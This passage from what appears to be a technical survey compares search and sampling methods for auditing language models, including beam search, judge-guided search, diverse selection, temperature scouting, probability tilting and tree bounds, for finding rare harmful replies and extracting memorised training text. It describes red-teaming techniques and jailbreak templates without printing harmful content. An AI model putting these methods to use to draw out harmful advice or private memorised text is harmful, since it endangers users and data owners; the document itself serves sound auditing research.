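| 2 | 0.81% | 24.75% | 4 |
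| 4 | 0.66% | 6.19% | 16 |
| 7 | 0.48% | 0.77% | 128 |
| 8 | 0.43% | 0.39% | 0 |

The harmful prefix becomes the most likely after eight further tokens. But at the seventh, 128 refusals are still more likely, so any beam narrower than 129 has dropped it by then. A beam of width 5 drops it at the third token and a beam of width 20 at the fifth. By the 20th token, it would have been about 1,300 times as likely as any single refusal.

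A search of width 129 takes about as much computation as 129 samples, which would have a 73% chance of including the harmful opening. The wide beam is therefore slightly better here, if the auditor happens to choose the right width. When the harmful opening is ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.001, the required width rises 16-fold to 2,049, while the average number of samples needed to find the opening rises only tenfold, to 1,000.

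One remedy is lookahead beam search, which *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) proposes. It adds to each prefix's score the best score it could gain within the next d tokens. In the example above, each token of lookahead halves the number of refusals the beam must hold. Looking three tokens ahead reduces the required width from 129 to 17, and with eight, a width of 1 is enough to find the harmful path. But the search must also examine the branches within the lookahead, up to 256 of them below the refusal opening at a depth of eight, so much of the computation moves from the beam to the lookahead.

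Wide beams find outputs of this kind. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied three text-generation tasks and found that wider beams increasingly returned outputs with a very unlikely token near the start and likely tokens after it. These outputs tended to score worse on quality, and quality stopped declining with beam width when they added a rule against such large early departures from the most likely token. The same rule would harm an audit because it removes replies that begin unusually and then continue fluently.

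### Unlikely openings

Bell and Fonseca remark that a dangerous answer may need only a few unlikely tokens at the start, which suggests an objection to the whole argument. If "Yes, you can" is the only improbable part, an auditor would only need to branch on the first few tokens and let the model finish each reply, rather than search a tree of 30 or 200 tokens.

The behaviour probability divides up in just this way:

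P(behaviour) = the sum, over all openings, of P(opening) × P(behaviour | opening)

Suppose "Yes" has a 0.1% probability as the first token, and 90% of the replies that begin with it are harmful. Plain sampling needs about 1,100 draws on average to find one of these harmful replies. If the decoding scheme allows 30 first tokens, including "Yes", an auditor can force each one and sample one reply from it. Those 30 replies have at least a 90% chance of including a harmful one. A few dozen more replies that start with "Yes" would give a fair estimate of the 90%. Multiplying that estimate by the known 0.1% gives their contribution to the behaviour probability, about 0.09%.

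The objection is sound, but it supports branching followed by sampling much more strongly than it supports a search for the likeliest complete output. Suppose that the dangerous answers in Bell and Fonseca's samples are rare only because of their first three tokens. For Llama and the court summons, the other 27 tokens would then have an average probability of about 0.56, so any particular continuation would have about one chance in six million. For Mistral and the Tylenol pills, the average would be about 0.91 and the chance about one in 11. Sampling from the right opening would work for both models, whereas a likelihood search from the same opening could soon find a typical Mistral answer but might have to go through millions of continuations to reach a typical Llama one.

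Xun and colleagues provide some indirect support for the importance of openings. They built systems that produce a chosen behaviour more often than the original model does, then let the original model influence the first tokens and write the rest of the reply alone. For every method they combined with the original model, the resulting examples of the behaviour were closer to those the original model produces by itself. This suggests that a model often continues an unusual reply unaided once it has started one. However, they attribute the improvement to reducing the systems' push towards the behaviour, which had been too strong.

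Branching on the first tokens is enough when the harmful openings are few enough to try, harm usually follows them, and harm rarely follows the common ones. The number of openings grows quickly with length. If each token has 30 choices, there are 900 openings of two tokens and 27,000 of three. Without top-k or a similar limit, any token in the vocabulary can come first, although an auditor can ignore the least likely ones if their combined probability is too small to matter.

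Replies with a common opening can add more to the behaviour probability than replies with a rare one. A reply may begin "No, you shouldn't ignore it" and then say that nothing will happen to people who ignore it. If 99% of replies start with "No" and only 0.1% of those turn harmful later, these harmful replies add 0.099% to the behaviour probability, slightly more than all the replies that start with "Yes". An auditor who sampled one reply per opening would almost certainly miss the harmful replies that start with "No".

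Some behaviours can start at any point in a reply. Suppose that at each of 200 tokens a model has a one in 20,000 chance of switching to another language. About 1% of its replies will then contain a switch, but only about one switch in 67 will occur in the first three tokens. Models that reason before they answer pose a similar problem, because their first tokens belong to the reasoning and the answer may begin thousands of tokens later. An auditor could sample the reasoning and branch at the start of the answer. But if the model has already settled on the harmful advice during its reasoning, the unlikely step came earlier, and branching adds nothing to what sampling the reasoning already found.

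## Experiments that compare beam search, sampling and guided search in audits

In theory, a likelihood search can find a harmful reply much sooner or much later than plain sampling. In experiments on real models, the two perform similarly on average but differ widely on particular models. The larger gains come from methods that use something besides likelihood, such as a judge's score, a measure of variety or a second set of probabilities. Each of these methods also changes what a success means for an audit.

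### Beam search against plain sampling

Lin and colleagues compared three methods on eight open-weight models, using 128 requests from two public collections of harmful prompts. The sampling method drew outputs until it found a harmful one or had processed as many tokens as their own guided search. Beam search had the same limit and returned the most likely output it found. A small language model served as the judge. The table gives the share of prompts for which each method found a harmful output:

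| Model | Sampling | Beam search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

Beam search succeeded on one to three more prompts than sampling on three models, and on one to nine fewer on the other five. Across all 1,024 model-prompt pairs, sampling succeeded on 234, beam search on 222 and guided search on 281. Differences of two or three prompts on a single model could easily be due to chance.

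Because beam search returned only its most likely output, it mainly tested whether the model's most likely reply was harmful. It succeeded almost as often as repeated sampling, so many of the successes probably came from prompts that the model answers readily, where almost any method would succeed.

Hajra and colleagues tested diverse beam search, the variant that penalises tokens already chosen by other groups in the beam. They used 100 prompts from each of four collections, generated 16 or 64 outputs per prompt and had a safety classifier look for at least one harmful output. Averaged over the four collections, the success rates were:

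| Model | Sampling, 16 | Diverse beam, 16 | Staged selection, 16 | Sampling, 64 | Diverse beam, 64 | Staged selection, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21% | 20% | 86% | 43% | 39% | 91% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 48% | 30% | 82% | 77% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 67% | 75% | 86% | 87% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 45% | 48% | 78% | 74% | 76% | 98% |
| All four | 45% | 43% | 83% | 70% | 61% | 96% |

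Staged selection, the paper's own method, looks for variety in meaning. On Qwen2.5 7B, diverse beam search beat sampling on every prompt collection at both list sizes. On Llama 2 13B, it did much worse than sampling, and producing four times as many outputs raised its success rate by only about eight percentage points, compared with 29 for sampling.

The earlier comparison of enumeration and sampling suggests a reason. Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful reply within 16 samples for two thirds of the prompts, so harmful replies were probably among its likelier outputs, which a likelihood search explores first. The Llama models refused more consistently. Empty outputs also took up many places in the beam on Llama 2 7B, and may have done so on the 13B model.

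Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every prompt, with every method they tested, to increase variety. These rates therefore don't describe the models' replies to the requests without the suffix.

### Letting a judge steer the search

Lin and colleagues call their guided search BOA. It begins with ten ordinary samples, which catch the easy cases. If none is harmful, it builds a queue of prefixes and ranks each one by how harmful the judge rates a few of its continuations. Early in these continuations, BOA samples uniformly from the tokens that the decoding scheme allows, because the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses. After that, it samples from the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent. It drops any prefix whose probability falls below a threshold.

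Judging continuations takes most of the time. With a quick filter for obvious refusals, batching and caching of earlier verdicts, BOA could judge about 9,700 continuations in the ten minutes allowed per prompt, roughly ten times as many as without these measures.

BOA's advantage was largest on Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded on 31 prompts and sampling on 15. On Qwen 2.5 72B, BOA succeeded on ten prompts, sampling on six and beam search on four. The comparison doesn't show how much of BOA's advantage came from the judge. Giving unlikely early tokens an equal chance is a form of branching on the opening, which can reveal rare replies without guidance.

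A judge-scored beam search did much worse in an experiment in *BLOOM-WILT* (2026). Skapars and Manino used BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and rates the conversations. In their main test, they looked for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, in 100 three-turn conversations. They measured behaviour presence, which is the judge's average rating on a ten-point scale, written as a percentage. This percentage isn't the share of harmful replies, and a harmless conversation still scores about 10%.

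The beam search kept three partial replies and extended each with three sampled continuations of 20 tokens. It then kept the three that the judge considered most likely to show the behaviour. Best-of-N sampling ran each conversation eight times and kept one version, chosen mainly for its rating. The two methods took the same time to run. Beam search reached 51.3% and best-of-N 51.0%, with standard errors above three points. A single ordinary run scored 23.5%, so the judge's guidance helped, but no more than picking from eight attempts. In tuning runs, larger beams took several times as long and did no better.

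A likely reason is that a judge can select only from the continuations that were sampled. If a harmful opening has a probability of 1%, nine sampled continuations include it about 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, the search can select only safe openings. BOA avoids this problem by deliberately trying unlikely openings, and its queue lets it return to a prefix it passed over.

### What the likelihood threshold means

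BOA counts a harmful output only if it is at least ε times as likely as the average sampled text of the same length, a threshold taken from the jailbreak oracle problem. Lin and colleagues estimated the average from replies to harmless prompts and set ε to one in 10,000 for their main results. They write that this setting corresponds to harmful replies that may appear once in every 10,000 generations.

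That reading would be right only if the average probability were close to one. The threshold is a ratio, and an output that just meets it is 10,000 times less likely than the average reply of the same length to a harmless prompt. If each token of an ordinary reply has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token output at the threshold would appear about once in 82,000 generations, a 100-token output once in 380 million and a 200-token output once in 14 trillion.

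Even as a ratio, the threshold needs careful interpretation, because models usually refuse harmful requests. Refusals tend to be worded alike, so a single refusal can be much more likely than an ordinary answer of the same length. The usual refusal could therefore be far more than 10,000 times as likely as a harmful output at the threshold.

The threshold also does not show how often the model gives harmful replies, whatever their wording. Finding one harmful output proves only that the behaviour probability is at least that output's own probability, which is very low for a long reply.

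Lin and colleagues also varied ε on Llama 3.1 8B. BOA succeeded on 12.5% of prompts with ε at 1, 24.2% at one in 10,000 and 31.3% at one in 100 million. With ε at 1, a harmful output has to be at least as likely as the average reply, and BOA did about as well as sampling (11.7%) and beam search (14.1%). Its advantage therefore seems to come from less likely outputs. Some of these may belong to behaviours that users will occasionally see and others may be too rare to matter, but BOA's results don't distinguish between them.

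### What a timeout leaves open

BOA timed out on 41% of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B and on 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the 8B model, it found a harmful output for 31 prompts, timed out on 89, and finished searching without finding one for only eight. With the 70B model, it finished without finding one for 58.

When BOA times out, the unsearched part of the tree may still contain a harmful output above the threshold, so the discovery rates are minimums. The rates are also hard to compare across models, since a model can have a low rate because it is safe or because its tree is too large to search in ten minutes.

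The searches didn't get far into the tree. On the 8B model, BOA had about 2.33 candidate tokens at each step and reached a depth of about 23 tokens. A tree with that much branching has some 280 million prefixes at that depth. On the 70B model, BOA had 1.77 candidates per step and reached about 17 tokens. The average refusal was 23 tokens long on the 8B model and 12 on the 70B, so BOA explored to about the depth at which a refusal ends. It covered later tokens only in the continuations it sampled for the judge. Lin and colleagues therefore present BOA as a way to find failures, not to verify that a model is safe.

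The decoding scheme affected the results more than the search method did. Under the default top-p setting, BOA succeeded on 24.2% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but under top-k with k at 5, 10 or 20 it succeeded on more than 90%. Top-k keeps unlikely tokens even when a model is almost certain to refuse. An auditor who searches under a looser scheme than the deployed model uses may therefore report replies that users could never receive.

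BOA had little success on a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal state during training so that it learns to resist attacks. BOA found nothing under the default scheme and succeeded on 2.3% of prompts under top-k with k at 5.

### Selecting for variety

Hajra and colleagues' staged selection, which they call progressive diverse population sampling, ranks partial outputs without a judge. To produce 16 outputs, it works in stages:

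1. Sample 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each.
2. Keep 256 of them and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and extend each by up to 256 tokens.

Each time the search prunes its partial outputs, it tries to keep a set that are fairly likely per token and far apart in meaning, as measured from the model's internal activity. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the search adds one partial output at a time, which guarantees at least half the best possible score.

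This works if refusals resemble one another but not harmful replies. If ten of the 1,024 openings depart from the usual refusal, a random choice of 16 would include at least one of them only about 15% of the time, but a choice based on distance in meaning is likely to keep several.

With 16 outputs, staged selection succeeded on 83% of prompts, compared with 45% for sampling. But the methods were matched on the number of finished outputs, not on computation. If every text runs to its full length, staged selection generates about 94,000 tokens to produce 16 outputs, which is equivalent to 184 complete samples of 512 tokens each. To produce 64 outputs, it generates as many tokens as 208 such samples.

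Sampling found a harmful output for 70% of prompts with 64 samples and for 96.5% with 1,024. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of about 80% for either 184 or 208 samples. At equal computation, the 16-output version (83%) may therefore have little or no advantage over sampling, while the 64-output version (96%) still has a clear advantage. Both versions also produce far fewer outputs to review, which matters when people do the judging.

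The measured running times are less favourable than the token counts. Producing 64 outputs took between 8% and 29% of the time needed for 1,024 samples, depending on the model and output length. The 29% was for Qwen3 14B at 512 tokens, which is long enough to draw about 300 samples.

Staged selection also found more varied failures. Its harmful replies to the HarmBench prompts had an average distance in meaning of 0.26 to 0.38 across the four models, compared with at most 0.24 for sampling. Between 56% and 71% of word pairs were distinct, slightly more than with sampling on three models and much more on Qwen2.5 7B. Diverse beam search scored lowest on both measures. Staged selection should do well on the first measure because it selects for distance in meaning, though Hajra and colleagues scored the finished replies with a separate embedding model.

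The variety was useful for training. They trained a model to avoid the harmful replies that each method had found, then tested it with 64 samples per prompt. Its failure rate fell from 75% to 24% with replies from staged selection, 36% with those from sampling and 41% with those from diverse beam search.

Larger models can be harder to search. On Qwen3 32B with one prompt collection, 1,024 samples succeeded on only 56% of prompts. With 64 outputs, staged selection succeeded on 43%, sampling on 15% and diverse beam search on 13%. Slightly rewording the prompts raised staged selection to 100% and sampling to 99%, so the wording mattered much more than the search method.

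### Sampling from altered probabilities

Auditors can also sample from the tree with different probabilities instead of searching it. Bell and Fonseca took an early step in this direction in 2024 with output scouting, which varies the temperature from one output to the next and records the probability each output would have had at the normal temperature. The method uses these records to estimate which length-normalised probabilities each temperature tends to produce. It then picks temperatures so that the outputs' length-normalised probabilities follow a target distribution chosen by the auditor.

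Asked whether to ignore a court summons, Llama 3 8B gave six dangerous answers in 1,000 ordinary samples. Scouting gave 19 per 1,000 with a target spread evenly over all normalised probabilities, and 28 with a target that favoured low probabilities. With the second target, scouting found dangerous answers in all 12 combinations of six questions and two models, at rates of 3 to 64 per 1,000 outputs. Ordinary sampling found any in only five. In total, scouting found 383 dangerous answers and ordinary sampling found 32.

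Much of the gain may come from higher temperatures alone. Bell and Fonseca compared scouting with sampling at the normal temperature of 0.5, not at a fixed higher temperature, so their results don't show whether matching a target distribution helps beyond raising the temperature. Very high temperatures also produced unintelligible text, which Bell and Fonseca discarded before counting.

The extra answers were much less likely as exact strings. For the court summons, their average normalised probability was 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the dangerous answers from ordinary sampling. When asked about firing a pregnant employee, both models gave 43 dangerous answers under scouting and none in 1,000 ordinary samples. Scouting kept the usual top-k limit of 30, so ordinary sampling could also produce this advice. But the result doesn't show whether users would see it once in 2,000 replies or once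 in a billion.

Raising the temperature makes all unlikely text more common, including nonsense. Skapars and Manino instead raise the probability of text that fits a chosen behaviour. Their method, LogitTilt, runs the model twice at each token, once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour. It then samples in proportion to

p × q^β

where p is the token's normal probability, q is its probability under the instruction and β sets the strength. Suppose that "Yes" normally has a probability of 3% and "No" has 97%, but that the instruction changes these to 95% and 5%. With β at 1.5, the chance of drawing "Yes" rises to about 72%. The method excludes tokens whose normal probability is below one in 10,000, so it can't force text that the model would almost never write.

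In the self-harm test, with about the same running time for each method, the results were:

| Method | Behaviour presence, first judge | Behaviour presence, second judge | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 51.0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| Judge-scored beam search | 51.3% | 45.5% | 21.6% |
| Fixed boost to words linked to the behaviour | 64.7% | 44.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewriting the user's messages between rounds | 66.2% | 55.4% | 27.6% |
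| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 96.0% | 37.1% |

The last column is a length-normalised probability under the unaltered model. LogitTilt's replies score highest on it, but users might still rarely see them. Multiplying two similar sets of probabilities favours tokens that are likely in both, which raises the average probability per token even when the behaviour as a whole is rare.

Skapars and Manino ran a separate test that gives a better idea of rarity. They counted how many ordinary samples it took before the best of them matched the rating of one LogitTilt reply to the same message. Over six pairs of a model and a behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The highest number came from the self-harm test on Qwen3.5-4B. So ordinary sampling finds equally bad replies, given enough attempts. An auditor who wanted to estimate the behaviour's frequency from LogitTilt's replies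 would have to correct for the altered probabilities, as importance sampling does.

LogitTilt depends on the model obeying the added instruction. Skapars and Manino included a harmless control behaviour, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation. LogitTilt raised its presence from 12% to 98% on Qwen3.5-4B, but on Gemma-4-E4B presence stayed at about 11%, the bottom of the scale. For dangerous medical advice on Gemma, LogitTilt scored 14% and best-of-N sampling scored 17%. A low LogitTilt score can mean that the behaviour is rare or that the model is hard to steer.

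### How judge errors affect a search

Any search that stops at the first flagged output can end in a false alarm, and the risk grows with the number of outputs judged. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% for ten outputs, 63% for 1,000, and close to 100% for the roughly 9,700 continuations that BOA can judge per prompt. Real errors aren't independent. A judge that classifies one standard refusal correctly will usually classify its near-copies correctly too, which makes false alarms less likely than these figures suggest. But guided search makes them more likely, because it moves towards outputs that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

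*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters on 6,642 replies that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests. One automated judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, but the human raters agreed on only 1,437, about 22%. (The paper gives 78% for that count and 22% for the 5,205 harmless replies, but the percentages match the counts only if they are swapped.) On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing.

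These figures exaggerate how often judges err on ordinary outputs, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. They are more relevant to a search that keeps only flagged outputs, since those are the ones an auditor will report. The study found that attacks that draw very many outputs benefited most from false alarms, and it recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting the request as a success. It is therefore hard to tell how much repeated sampling really helps. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that adding it to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. The paper scored outputs with StrongREJECT, a judge designed to raise few false alarms, but the human raters mostly rejected StrongREJECT's flags.

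Lin and colleagues chose the judge that gave BOA the highest success rate in a development test on Llama 2 7B. The rate was 35% with a simple word filter and between 53% and 70% with five versions of a language-model judge. A judge that raises more false alarms would also produce a higher rate, so this test can't show which judge was most accurate.

Skapars and Manino had a second, stronger model re-rate the conversations. It scored most methods lower, and the fixed word boost fell from 65% to 45%, the same as best-of-N sampling. LogitTilt still led the next-best method in the table by about 40 points. One judge's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but two language models can make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still consistently wrong according to the human labels.

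Hajra and colleagues kept the judge out of their selection step partly because a search guided by a judge will miss the failures that the judge can't recognise. Their success rates still depend on how a classifier labels the finished outputs. Bell and Fonseca had people read every output, which is practical for 1,000 answers of 30 tokens but not for the number of outputs that BOA examines.

### What the auditor has to know beforehand

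The methods with the largest gains need the most information about the target. BOA needs a judge that can score unfinished replies for the kind of harm in question. LogitTilt needs a description of the behaviour, which a language model uses to write the added instruction. Skapars and Manino concede that scenarios the auditing model can't generate go untested.

Their results also show that such a search can be narrow. When they re-rated each set of conversations for the other seven behaviours, most scores were near the bottom of the scale, although some behaviours overlapped. Conversations steered towards self-harm, for instance, scored 10% for racial bias and 16% for dangerous medical advice. Auditors want this narrowness in a targeted test, but it means a search for one behaviour may reveal almost nothing about another.

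Staged selection and output scouting generate outputs without a description of the target behaviour, so a reader could notice a failure nobody had defined. Both still start from prompts the auditor chose, and in these experiments the prompts already pointed to a known danger.

All the models were open-weight, and most were small. Skapars and Manino used models with 3 to 4.5 billion parameters, Bell and Fonseca used two with 7 and 8 billion, and the largest in Lin and colleagues' tests had 72 billion. The leading commercial models are much more capable, and outsiders usually can't see the token probabilities these methods need. Many of those models also reason at length before they answer, so a tree search that gets 23 tokens deep in ten minutes wouldn't reach the reply an auditor wants to judge.

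## What a searched tree can prove about total probability

The guided searches in the last section stop at the first harmful output. If a search continues, an auditor can add up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs it finds, because the search computes each output's probability and never returns the same output twice. This total is a guaranteed minimum for the behaviour probability. Adding the probability of the unvisited part of the tree gives a maximum.

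### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose that a search has explored part of the tree for the question about a court summons, with these invented results:

| Part of the tree | Probability | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "No, you must reply." | 50% | Harmless |
| "No, never." | 25% | Harmless |
| Other outputs that start with "No" | 15% | Unexplored |
| Outputs that start with "It" | 7% | Unexplored |
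| "Yes, you can." | 2% | Harmful |
| Other outputs that start with "Yes" | 1% | Unexplored |

The behaviour probability is at least 2%, because the search has found a harmful output with that probability. The unexplored parts hold another 23%. Even if every output in them were harmful, the behaviour probability would be only 25%. In general:

harmful probability found ≤ P(behaviour) ≤ harmful probability found + unexplored probability

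If the search then finds "It depends on the court", a harmless output with a probability of 6%, the upper bound falls to 19%. If it finds another harmful output with a probability of 0.5%, the lower bound rises to 2.5%. The upper bound stays at 19%, because that 0.5% moves from the unexplored total to the harmful total.

These bounds have no sampling error, and they hold regardless of how the search selected which branches to explore. They depend on the judge's verdicts being correct and on the search using the same decoding scheme that users get.

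The upper bound is also one minus the total probability of the harmless outputs found. To prove that a behaviour is rarer than one in a million, a search would therefore have to find harmless outputs that together hold 99.9999% of the probability. In Eikema and Aziz's translation tests, 1,000 samples covered about 9% of the probability on average, even for the best language pair. If 1,000 outputs like these were all judged harmless, the tree would prove only that the behaviour probability is below about 91%. Treated as a random sample, the same outputs would put it below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This figure is much lower because a random sample is evidence about the outputs nobody drew, whereas the upper bound is calculated as if all of those were harmful.

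Lin and colleagues accept a similar limit for their guided search. When a search finishes without finding a harmful output, the result applies only to what was searched, and a timeout gives a provisional result.

### Memorised training text

The lower bound is most useful when a few likely outputs account for much of a behaviour's probability, as they often do when a model has memorised part of its training data. Auditors test for memorisation because a model that can reproduce private emails or copyrighted books creates legal and privacy risks.

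An early example is *The Secret Sharer* (2019), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted random numbers in training text as artificial secrets, then recovered them with a shortest-path search, which is a form of best-first search. The length of each branch was the negative logarithm of its token's probability, so the shortest path led to the most likely output.

The usual test for memorisation of real text is to prompt the model with the start of a training passage, decode greedily and check whether the output matches the rest exactly. Cooper and colleagues show how this can fail, using a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people". Given the first 25 tokens, Llama 1 13B's greedy output differed from the book by one token, so the passage would not count as memorised. But the exact ending had a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it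 about once in seven attempts. The exact ending and versions that differed slightly from it, mostly in punctuation, had a total probability of at least 71.6%.

In this report's terms, near-verbatim copying is a behaviour, and the judge is a simple calculation. An output counts if at most five single-token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) turn it into the original text. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion outputs are within two replacements of the original. Nearly all of them have negligible probability, since a model that has memorised a passage will hardly ever write an unrelated word such as "jazz" where the book has "the".

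### Adding up the matches

Cooper and colleagues search for the likely members of this set with a method they call decoding-constrained beam search. For each 100-token passage, it works as follows:

1. Use the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the other 50 as the target.
2. Run beam search with a width of 20 under top-k with k = 40. Each prefix has 40 possible next tokens, whose probabilities the search rescales to add up to one.
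3. Skip the pruning after the last token, which leaves up to 800 complete outputs instead of 20.
4. Keep the outputs within five edits of the target and add up their probabilities.

The sum of the outputs' probabilities is a lower bound on the total because each output is counted once, with its exact probability under the decoding scheme. Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable if this sum reaches 0.1%. The search can stop early when its most probable prefix has a probability below 0.1% divided by 800, because 800 outputs with probabilities that low could not add up to 0.1%.

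The lack of variety that makes beam search a poor way to survey a model's replies is an advantage here, since the auditor wants many close variants of one text. The costs for a passage with a probability of 0.1% are:

| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| One greedy output | 99 |
| Beam search, width 20 | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples, for a 95% chance of at least one match | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples, for an estimate with a standard error of 10% of its value | 4,900,050 |

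The comparison with 100,000 samples somewhat overstates beam search's advantage, because sampling gives an unbiased estimate, whereas the search gives only a lower bound. Likelier passages also need fewer samples. At a probability of 1%, about 10,000 samples give the same relative accuracy.

For one *Gatsby* passage with a probability of about 1% under Llama 2 7B, Cooper and colleagues compared the lower bound with an estimate from repeated runs of 10,000 samples. The bound was 89.4% of the estimate. A run of 20 samples, which took about as much compute as the search, produced no match.

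They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. The share that they could extract depended on both the decoding method and the definition of a match:

| Method | Exact matches only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Counting near matches raised the number of extractable passages from 142 to 257. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cut-off, so the method was not just detecting predictable prose.

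Exact matching can miss a passage completely. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages were extractable only when near matches counted. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens fell outside the top 40. The near-verbatim probability of the 1,606 passages averaged 8.6% and reached 86.3% at its highest. In one typical case, the only difference was that the model left out a space after a dash.

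Lawsuits now often cite papers on extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite them do not always check whether the evidence comes from a valid procedure or supports the whole claim. A lower bound from beam search shows only that the model, given a particular 50-token prompt and decoding scheme, copies the passage with at least a certain probability. It doesn't show how often users will enter that prompt.

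### How much the beam misses

Cooper and colleagues prove that a beam of width B never drops a prefix with a probability above 1/(B + 1). The beam would drop such a prefix only if B others were at least as likely, and the probabilities of all B + 1 would then add up to more than 100%. At a width of 20, the guarantee covers outputs with a probability above 4.8%. Extending it to every output above 0.1% would take a width of about 1,000.

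For most extractable passages, no single output has a probability above 4.8%, so whether an output stays in the beam depends on how its probability is spread along the text. If a 50-token output has a probability of 0.1%, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 87%. At most nine tokens can have a probability of 50% or less, so at least 41 are above 50% and must be the model's first choice. Such an output usually stays in the beam, but it can still be dropped if its unlikely tokens come first, like the harmful path in the earlier example that needed a beam of width 129.

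One pass of the model over a known text gives the text's exact probability without any search, so it can show how many exact copies beam search misses. On *Winnie-the-Pooh*, this direct calculation found 668 passages that Llama 2 70B would reproduce exactly with a probability of at least 0.1%. Beam search of width 20 found 624, about 7% fewer.

A modified search drops any prefix that no continuation can bring within five edits of the target, which makes room in the beam for prefixes that can still match. This raised the number of exact matches to 658 and the number of passages with near matches from 895 to 962. It also ran about 10% faster than the ordinary version on this model. Doubling the beam width to 40 raised the number of passages with near matches only to 988 and nearly doubled the running time.

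The small gain from a wider beam suggests that the search finds most of what is there, but doesn't prove it, because both widths favour the same likely region of the tree. The probability of near matches can't be calculated directly as a check. The definition of a match affects the count more than the beam's width does. When Cooper and colleagues applied BLEU, a measure of overlap used in translation, to the ordinary search's outputs, the count rose from 895 to 1,012. Most of the additional passages were plainly copies, but changes in line breaks or punctuation had put them more than five edits away.

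Beam search also gives an upper bound, which Cooper and colleagues describe as almost always very loose. Suppose the 800 outputs hold 5% of the total probability, including 1% held by matches. The other 95% is unexplored, so the upper bound is 96%. The modified search can lower this figure by excluding discarded prefixes that could never have led to a match, but the bound often remains loose. This hardly matters for memorisation, where the aim is to show that copying occurs, but an auditor who wants to show that a behaviour is rare needs the upper bound.

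### Keeping a fixed share of the probability

Another approach tries to control the unexplored probability from the start. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, adapted model checking, a technique that engineers use to calculate the probability that a system ever reaches a given state. Their tool, LLMChecker, builds a tree with three settings:

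- α is the share of the next-token probability to keep. At each prefix, the tool takes the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α.
- k is the most tokens that it will keep at any prefix, even if they fall short of α.
- L is the number of tokens after which it stops.

This resembles top-p combined with top-k, except that the tool doesn't rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. At each prefix, it assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end node that represents all unexplored continuations. The retained branches therefore keep their true probabilities, and the sum over those that show the behaviour is a lower bound on the behaviour's total probability.

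The trees grow quickly. With α at 0.8, k at 15 and L at 5, Mistral 7B's continuations of "The player won because" produced a tree of 255,085 nodes, which took more than six hours to build and about seven to check. The check gave a 3.65% probability that the text would lean towards male terms within five tokens. The true figure could be far higher. Even if the limit k never took effect, up to 67% of the probability could be unexplored, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33.

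Gross and colleagues also ran a small test of the cap on Gemma 2B, with α at 0.9 and only two tokens. With the cap effectively off, the tree had 9,637 nodes and the probability of male terms was 0.005. With k at 9, the tree had 499 nodes and the probability was 0.004. The cap removed about 95% of the nodes and perhaps a fifth of the measured probability, though the second figure is imprecise because the probabilities are rounded.

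In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to harmful requests and call the method bounded continuation analysis. Their program runs much faster because it expands all prefixes of the same length together. A language model judges the text at the end of each branch. They tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. For a separate check, they put 30 of the requests into each of 18 jailbreak templates, standard wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. They then drew 100 samples for each of the 540 combinations and had a different judge label them.

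| Model | Harmful greedy outputs, plain requests | Harmful probability in the tree, plain requests | Rank correlation with sampled rates, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.53 |

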